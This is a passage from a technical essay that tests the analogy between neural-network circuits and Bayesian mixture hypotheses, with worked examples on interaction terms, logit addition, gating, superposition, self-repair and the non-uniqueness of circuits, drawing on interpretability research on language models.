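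Young and Witbrock suggest that one could create such a mixture in a single network by building a network to emulate each Turing machine, then averaging the networks' weights in proportion to the machines' probabilities. But averaging weights isn't the same as averaging predictions. If a signal passes through two weights in succession, the settings (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both leave it unchanged, while their average, (0, 0), blocks it. Young and Witbrock acknowledge the related problem that all the emulated machines would have to store their states in the same neurons. They list searching for subnetworks that emulate separate functions as future work.

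### In-context learning

After training, the networks in these experiments keep their weights fixed and adapt to each new sequence as they read it. Language models similarly learn from a few worked examples in a prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite research by Xie and others in which models do this by inferring a concept that the examples share, which amounts to implicit Bayesian inference. They suggest that in-context learning could be a sign that models roughly approximate Solomonoff induction.

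In their own experiments, however, even the largest Transformers stopped matching the mixture on sequences longer than those in training. An exact Bayesian mixture would not have this problem, because it applies the same update after every symbol.

Whether a network's predictions match those of a mixture also depends on which tasks the mixture contains. Suppose a network trains on sequences from only two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time. Its next input is 100 throws of a new coin, 60 of them heads. The mixture over the two training coins gives the 80% coin $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, times the weight of the 20% coin, so it gives the next throw an 80% chance of heads. A mixture that starts with equal weight on every possible bias would give it about 60%.

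A network that predicted 60% would deviate from the mixture over its training tasks, but it would predict new coins better. Long sequences from the training coins would barely distinguish the two mixtures, because both would soon give forecasts close to 20% or 80%. Calling in-context learning Bayesian is therefore not very informative until someone specifies the tasks and their prior weights, and tests the model on data where different choices give different forecasts.

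### Looking for hypotheses inside a network

The experiments on universal and Markov data compare only outputs. To show that a network also aggregates, researchers would need to find internal components whose outputs match the forecasts of particular hypotheses and whose weights match those hypotheses' posterior probabilities. This would be practical with a small, known set of sources, because the correct posterior would be easy to calculate.

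If a network mixes predictors, some quantity inside it would have to track their weights over many sequences. With the three predictors from the first section, the weight of the 0.9 predictor is 0.744 after three 1s and falls to 0.367 if the next bit is a 0. But an investigator could also calculate these weights from the counts in the table-lookup network, which has no voters, so a correlation wouldn't be enough to show mixing. A stronger test would be to remove the component that corresponds to the 0.9 predictor and rescale the other weights. After three 1s, the forecast should then drop from 0.797 to 0.498. A mixture adds probabilities, so the network would also have to do this addition before producing its final logits.

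Even a network that computed the mixture exactly might not have one component per hypothesis. There are 458,330 binary context trees of depth at most five, but context tree weighting computes the mixture over all of them with 63 nodes, one for each context. At each node, it averages the prediction from stopping there with the prediction from looking one bit further back. If a network had learned this method, researchers would have to look for components that represent contexts, with weights that match the posterior probability of stopping at each one.

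## How interactions between circuits limit the analogy

Showing that a network works like a Bayesian mixture requires finding a component for each hypothesis and showing that the components act separately. Hänni's account leaves out interactions between circuits, though he thought a better one would describe an "ecology of circuits". He hoped the interactions would be only a higher-order correction to the simple sum.

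To make this precise, imagine switching circuits on and off while the input stays the same. We can write the output as

$$f = f_0 + \sum_i a_i + \sum_{i<j} b_{ij} + \dots,$$

where the sums run over the circuits that are on. Here $f_0$ is the output with every circuit off, $a_i$ is the change from switching on circuit $i$ alone, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra change from having both $i$ and $j$ on. Hänni's hope is justified if everything after the first sum is small in total. It isn't enough for each term to be small, because 100 circuits have 4,950 pairs.

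Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured interactions within groups of 12 neurons in three small language models. The models answered questions that need two facts in succession, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz overwrote 12 neurons with the values they take when the model answers only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer, such as France instead of Paris. Yavuz repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of each group. A scaled sum of the single-neuron effects explained 84 to 90% of the variation, depending on the model, and only 22 of 2,112 neuron pairs clearly departed from additivity.

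These results are encouraging for Hänni, with two reservations. First, the subsets had about 20% less effect than the sum of their neurons' separate effects, and many undetected interactions could have produced this shortfall. Spread evenly over a group's 66 pairs, it is about 0.3% per pair, far below the 5% threshold for an interaction. Second, Yavuz chose the neurons by their individual effects, which would tend to miss neurons that matter only in combination.

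### Learning from the error that others leave

In a mixture, a hypothesis's weight relative to another depends only on their priors and their own records. To see how a network differs, suppose its output is $a\,u(x) + b\,v(x)$, where $u$ and $v$ are two fixed components, and gradient descent adjusts $a$ and $b$ to reduce half the mean squared error on a target $y$. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \mathbb E[uy] - a\,\mathbb E[u^2] - b\,\mathbb E[uv].$$

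The first term measures how well $u$ matches the target by itself. The last term depends on how much of $u$'s contribution $v$ already provides.

Suppose that $u$, $v$ and $y$ each have a mean square of 1, that $\mathbb E[uy] = 0.8$, and that $\mathbb E[vy] = 0.6$. The final weights then depend on the overlap between the two components:

| Overlap $\mathbb E[uv]$ | Final weight of $u$ | Final weight of $v$ |
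|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.37 | −0.63 |

A Bayesian who treated $u$ and $v$ as rival predictors with a noise variance of 1 would favour $u$ by 20 nats after 100 typical examples, whatever the overlap. Gradient descent might give $v$ a large weight, no weight, or a negative weight, whereas a posterior weight can't be negative.

At the start of training, $a$ and $b$ are close to zero, so the last two terms of the equation nearly vanish and each component grows according to its own match with the target. This is why the waves in He and colleagues' modular-addition networks could grow independently at first. Although the interaction is small early on, it can determine the final weights. With an overlap of 0.75, for example, $v$ initially grows at a rate of 0.6 but ends with a weight of zero.

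Boosting is a closer comparison than Bayesian updating. *Peirce in the Machine*, Bruce Rushing's philosophical paper on ways to combine predictors, describes boosting as a method that trains weak predictors one after another, each on the errors of earlier ones. In AdaBoost, the best-known version, if the first predictor gets 30% of the examples wrong, those examples receive half of the total weight in the next round. A copy of the first predictor would then have a weighted accuracy of exactly 50%, so it would add nothing. Bayesian updating, however, never changes the relative odds of two copies of a hypothesis in a mixture.

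A network also differs from boosting because it trains all its circuits at once and keeps changing the ones it learned first. Better predictors can still tend to get more weight. Lyle and colleagues found this tendency even when each of their networks trained on the error left by the others.

### Correlated errors

Adding many weak circuits helps only to the extent that their errors cancel. As with Olson and colleagues' sub-networks, if the errors of $m$ circuits each have variance $s^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, their average has variance $s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{m}\right)$. This is the sum of the $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances, divided by $m^2$. With 100 circuits and $s^2 = 1$, the variance is 0.01 if the errors are uncorrelated. At $r = 0.1$ it is 0.109, about the same as for nine independent circuits, and adding more circuits hardly helps because the variance can't fall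 below 0.1. At $r = -0.005$ it is about 0.005, half of what independent circuits would give. Even a very small correlation between pairs can therefore have a large effect on the variance of the average.

Hänni predicted that training would select circuits that cover each other's weaknesses. He therefore expected the fraction of circuits that make an error on an input to vary less between inputs than it would if the circuits were drawn independently. If 100 independent circuits are each wrong on 40% of inputs, the standard deviation of this fraction is about 4.9 percentage points. A correlation of −0.005 between the errors of each pair of circuits would reduce it to about 3.5.

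Differences in difficulty could easily hide this effect. Suppose each circuit is wrong on 50% of the inputs in a hard half and 30% of those in an easy half. Even if the circuits are independent at each level of difficulty, the standard deviation rises to about 11 points. A fairer test would compare the circuits of one network with a set of circuits taken one each from many separately trained networks. The hard inputs would be the same for both sets, but only the circuits in the first would have trained together.

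Nobody seems to have published this measurement. Olson and colleagues found positive correlations, but not between circuits that training had selected.

Negatively correlated noise is not enough to show that training selected circuits to complement each other, as modular addition illustrates. With a modulus of 23, each of the 11 frequencies gives every wrong answer a score, and we can treat the variation among those scores as noise. The noise of any two frequencies has a correlation of exactly −0.1, the lowest value possible for 11 equally correlated circuits, so the noise cancels completely when all 11 are combined. This correlation follows from the geometry of waves on a circle, so any distinct frequencies chosen at random would have it too.

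### Multiplying probabilities and changing the weights

A mixture averages its hypotheses' probabilities, while a network adds logits, which has the effect of multiplying the probabilities and then rescaling them.

If circuit $i$ has probabilities $p_i$ and its logits have weight $w_i$, the network's prediction is

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\prod_i p_i(y\mid x)^{w_i},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights needn't add up to 1, and they can be negative. A circuit with a negative weight makes the answers it favours less likely.

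Adding circuits' logits is riskier than averaging their predictions because it can count the same evidence more than once. If a predictor in a mixture is replaced by ten copies that split its prior weight, the mixture's forecasts stay the same. If a network adds the logits of ten copies that each give an answer 90%, the odds for that answer rise from 9 to 1 to about 3.5 billion to 1. If the answer is wrong, the log loss is about 32 bits, compared with 3.3 for one copy. Training can prevent this by shrinking the copies' weights, because each circuit's gradient depends on the error that remains in their combined output. This dependence between circuits makes it safer to add their logits, but it also undermines the comparison with Bayesian updating.

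A network's prediction can be far from an average of its circuits' probabilities even when their logits add exactly, with no interaction terms, so this difference is not a higher-order correction. A product of predictors describes such a network better than a mixture does, but the guarantee from the first section, that a mixture loses at most $-\log_2 w(i)$ bits more than hypothesis $i$, doesn't apply to a product.

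A network can also change the weights of its circuits from one input to the next. A Bayesian mixture's weights depend on past data, not on the question it must now answer. Rushing compares Bayesian averaging with a mixture of experts, an architecture in which a gating function $G_i(x)$ chooses how much weight each expert receives on each input:

$$h(x) = \sum_i G_i(x)\,f_i(x).$$

The absolute value of $x$, for example, equals $-x$ for negative inputs and $x$ for positive ones. A gate that switches between these two straight lines can reproduce it, but a fixed weighted average of them cannot, because the average is always another straight line. ReLU neurons act as such gates in ordinary networks, and two of them are enough to compute an absolute value.

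Rushing argues that gating explains why mixtures of experts often predict better than Bayesian averages, despite the Bayesian guarantees. He measures capacity by the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way, which is 3 for straight lines in a plane. He proves that if a gate sends each input on the real line to one of $n$ experts from a class with VC dimension $m$, the resulting class of mixtures has a VC dimension of at least $nm$. The result requires the experts' class to stay the same when its inputs are shifted, as the class of linear classifiers does.

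The theorem doesn't establish a gap by itself, because the general upper limit he cites for a fixed-weight ensemble of $n$ such classifiers is also about $nm$, apart from constants and logarithms. His argument relies on the fact that many ensembles fall well below that limit. His experiments show the gap more directly. On the simplest data sets, Bayesian averages of logistic regressions did about as well as mixtures of experts with two to four logistic regressions. As the boundaries between the classes became more curved, the accuracy of the Bayesian averages fell to only modestly above chance, while the mixtures stayed accurate, though the two-expert mixture got somewhat worse.

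Rushing concedes that the advantage would probably disappear if the Bayesian method had the right models to average. Solomonoff induction already includes those models, because a program can contain a gate. Gating is therefore a much bigger problem for Hänni's version of the analogy, which treats circuits as the hypotheses, than for Bushnaq's, which treats whole networks as the hypotheses. The effect of gating can also be large. If inputs are spread evenly around zero, the best fixed combination of the lines x and −x for approximating the absolute value is zero everywhere, so it captures none of the variation.

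### Circuits that make no prediction

The hypotheses in a mixture all predict the same thing, but many circuits in a deep network only supply information to later ones. Suppose a network computes the parity of three bits in two steps. The first circuit finds the parity of the first two bits, and the second combines this with the third bit. If we used the first circuit's output to predict the final label, it would be right exactly half the time. A Bayesian update based on those predictions would never favour the circuit over a coin flip, even though the network can't do the task without it.

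In this network, neither circuit improves the prediction when the other is off, but both together make it perfect. The improvement comes entirely from the interaction, so no expansion that treats $b_{12}$ as a correction to $a_1$ and $a_2$ could describe the network.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) separates a component's direct effect from its indirect effects. The direct effect is what the component itself adds to a word's final logit, which is approximately the sum of these contributions from all components. The indirect effects come from later components that use its output. In the Eiffel Tower question, a circuit that identifies France may contribute to the answer mainly by allowing later circuits to look up the capital.

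*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the circuits researchers find often depend on the rest of the network. Most search methods replace the outputs of everything outside the circuit with averages or with values from other inputs, which keep much of the original information. If researchers set those outputs to zero instead, the circuit typically stops working. Chen and colleagues call a subnetwork that also works under this stricter test a "sheaf".

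One could instead define a hypothesis as a complete chain of circuits from input to output. Each chain would then make a prediction, but chains with the same first step would share errors, and any change to that step would alter all of them. There would also be many more hypotheses than circuits. With ten steps and three different circuits available for each, 30 circuits would form 59,049 chains.

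### Sharing neurons and weight norm

Programs in a Solomonoff inductor run separately, while circuits in a network often share neurons. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction nearly perpendicular to the others, which researchers call superposition. Because the directions are not exactly perpendicular, each feature interferes slightly with the others.

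*Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) shows how to embed many small networks in one large network. Each of the $T$ small networks has $m$ neurons per layer and $d$ dimensions for passing information between layers. The large network has $M$ neurons per layer and $D$ such dimensions. The construction works only if a small number $k$ of the small networks are active at once and each small network can tolerate some noise.

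The error has two sources. Read-in interference occurs because the small networks' directions overlap, so an inactive network receives a small input from the active ones. Read-out interference occurs because the small networks share neurons, and two active networks may require the same neuron to take different values. Bushnaq and Mendel reduce the read-out error by representing each small-network neuron with about $\log M$ neurons of the large network and averaging over them. As the large network gets wider, the read-out error vanishes and the read-in error dominates.

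To estimate the read-in error, let $a$ bound the size of the small networks' activations and $w$ the strength of their input weights. The leak from one active network into another has a size of about $wa\sqrt{d/D}$. Each large-network neuron serves about $Tm\log M/M$ small networks. Bushnaq and Mendel treat the sources of noise as independent, so their squares add up, and the total error is of order

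$$\epsilon \sim wa\sqrt{\frac{kTmd\,\log M}{MD}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of active circuits therefore doubles the noise. In the limit of large networks, the number of weights needed is roughly proportional to $k$ times the small networks' total number of weights, so sharing neurons doesn't let the large network contain more separate operations than it has weights.

The advantage at practical sizes may be small. With $M = D = 10{,}000$, $m = d = 10$, $k = 10$ and $wa = 1$, and ignoring the unknown constants, the formula gives a limit of about 2,700 small networks if each can tolerate an error of 0.5. If each can tolerate an error of only 0.1, the limit is about 110, which is fewer than the 1,000 that would fit if each had its own neurons.

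Bushnaq and other researchers later tested an adjusted version of the construction. They set the weights of a six-layer network by hand, with 1,000 neurons per layer, so that it contained many small circuits that each used four neurons per layer. The network could have held 250 circuits if none of them shared neurons, and the asymptotic theory suggested a limit of around 62,500, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In practice, it was hard to fit in even about 500 without the noise growing out of control in the first few layers. When the noise is large enough, inactive circuits switch on by mistake and add more noise.

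Interference fits Hänni's idea of a higher-order correction well when circuits resist noise and are rarely active together, but the correction fails abruptly once the noise exceeds what the circuits can tolerate. Bushnaq and his co-authors suspect that real language models contain far fewer independent circuits than this theory allows, and that facts with the same answer share neurons. For example, the location of the Eiffel Tower and the capital of France could both use a general circuit for the answer "Paris". Sharing would save space, but the two facts would no longer be separate hypotheses.

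Circuits can also affect each other without sharing neurons. Vaintrob points out that parallel circuits share a limited total weight norm, so each may be regularised much more strongly than it would be alone. Suppose the total squared norm is fixed at 100. A single circuit can have a norm of 10, but if 25 circuits share the total equally, each has a norm of only 2. If these are two-layer ReLU circuits without biases, each one's output is then 25 times smaller, because it grows with the square of the circuit's norm.

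The weights in a mixture must add up to 1, so adding a hypothesis shrinks all the others by the same factor. Circuits that share a limited weight norm also shrink when a new one forms, but the deeper ones lose more of their output. Halving the norm divides the output of a two-layer circuit by 4 and that of a three-layer circuit by 8, so a new circuit changes the relative importance of the existing ones.

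Ordinary weight decay doesn't impose a fixed budget, since the penalties on separate weights add up. Any competition between separate circuits must come from the training loss or another constraint. Vaintrob deliberately leaves the shared resource vague. If circuits otherwise behave independently, as he conjectures, the shared budget would change each circuit's effective prior, and the simple sum would still be a good description of the network.

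### Self-repair

Removing a hypothesis from a mixture doesn't change what the others predict. In language models, removing one component often changes the outputs of later ones in a way that partly makes up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer increased the effect of another. This makes it unclear which of the two layers is responsible for the model's answer.

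Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for individual attention heads in several families of language models across the full range of training text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, and replacing its output with one from unrelated text lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model predicted better without the head.

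By one estimate, layer normalisation, which divides the combined signal by its overall size, accounts for possibly 30% of the self-repair. Removing a head often makes the combined signal smaller, so what remains is divided by a smaller number and amplified. If the right word has a logit of 15, amplifying it by 2% restores 0.3. A mixture does something similar when it loses a hypothesis, because the weights of the remaining hypotheses all rise by the same factor. This part of self-repair is therefore compatible with the analogy.

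The rest requires particular components to respond. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components don't switch on as backups. Instead, they oppose the main signal all the time, and their opposition shrinks when the signal does. The researchers studied four language models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two core neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers adjusted the signal in these neurons from its normal value, $\lambda = 1$, through no signal, $\lambda = 0$, to the opposite signal, $\lambda = -1$. The contribution of a later component $r$ followed

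$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 components that the core neurons could affect, 52 were counterweights (components with a negative $\gamma_r$) and 16 reinforced the signal. Lines fitted to the contributions at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two other values fairly well.

Counterweights would explain why a network appears to have backups for a kind of damage that never happens in training. The evidence comes mainly from one task, and the researchers chose components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. In their tests, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the effect, much less than Rushing and Nanda's figure for ordinary text.

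If Ahmad and colleagues are right, self-repair follows a simple rule but can still be large. In one model, a single counterweight lowered the intact model's total effect by 5.7 nats, compared with a total of 18.8. When the researchers reversed the core signal strongly enough, the same neuron raised the effect by 8.7 nats. The contributions might add up again if one counted a counterweight's response as part of the core neuron's own effect, but the counterweight would then no longer be a separate hypothesis.

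### Which circuits are the hypotheses?

To compare a circuit's weight with a posterior probability, researchers need to know which circuits the network contains. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria give a unique answer. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the parity of two bits, then ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed the function perfectly. The neurons of each subnetwork could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network, most of them incompatible with each other.

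Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last layers, a small subnetwork with three layers of three neurons and one output, alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The number of explanations for the logic-gate networks rose quickly with network size, but fell when a network learned up to four functions at once. Networks that learn many tasks may therefore have fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their toy networks differ greatly from language models.

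The problem also appears in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Chen and colleagues searched for subnetworks that could complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. They penalised each new subnetwork for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the subnetworks they found always preferred the right name, but had only 96 connections in common out of 1,158 in one and 1,289 in the other. This overlap of 4.1% was close to what chance would produce.

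Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist in the model, but a subnetwork that succeeds after everything else has been set to zero needn't carry out a computation that the intact model uses. The search chooses connections specifically to make the subnetwork succeed, and the theorems on strong lottery tickets show that such pruning can produce a working circuit even from random weights.

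Another result suggests a strong interaction. Keeping only the connections outside the first subnetwork gave 46% accuracy, about the same as guessing between the two names. Those connections include all but 96 of the second subnetwork's. Either the 96 shared connections are essential to the second subnetwork, or the many additional connections disrupt it. Either way, the two subnetworks don't behave like separate predictors whose outputs the model adds.

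Yavuz looked for alternatives using a less flexible method that changed neurons inside an otherwise intact model. Changing all 12 neurons altered the model's preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, the group contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each alter the answer on their own. This was more common when the model was less confident, as expected if several small contributions separate the two answers and changing enough of any of them can change which answer the model prefers. Two such subsets can exist even if the neurons' contributions simply add up.

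Researchers disagree about whether structurally different circuits carry out different computations. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which different circuits carried out the same computation, but reports that its own circuits were not interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that models sometimes run several imperfect copies of an algorithm in parallel. If the different circuits are copies, one could group them and treat each group as a single hypothesis. This would resemble Vaintrob's picture, in which neurons that share a job together represent one part of a circuit.

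The size of the units used to define a circuit also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and Boolean logic. Circuits made of whole attention heads and feedforward blocks were consistent within a task, but different tasks used largely the same blocks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but not consistent within it. Neither level gives a stable list of hypotheses with distinct functions.

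A mixture's list of hypotheses isn't unique either. We could combine the 0.9 and 0.5 predictors from the first section into one hypothesis with a prior weight of 0.75 without changing any forecast, and the loss bound would hold for either list. Hänni's proposal needs more because he claims that the network's weights contain particular computations. Treating interactions as a correction doesn't help with that claim, since $a_i$ and $b_{ij}$ have no definite values until someone has chosen the circuits.
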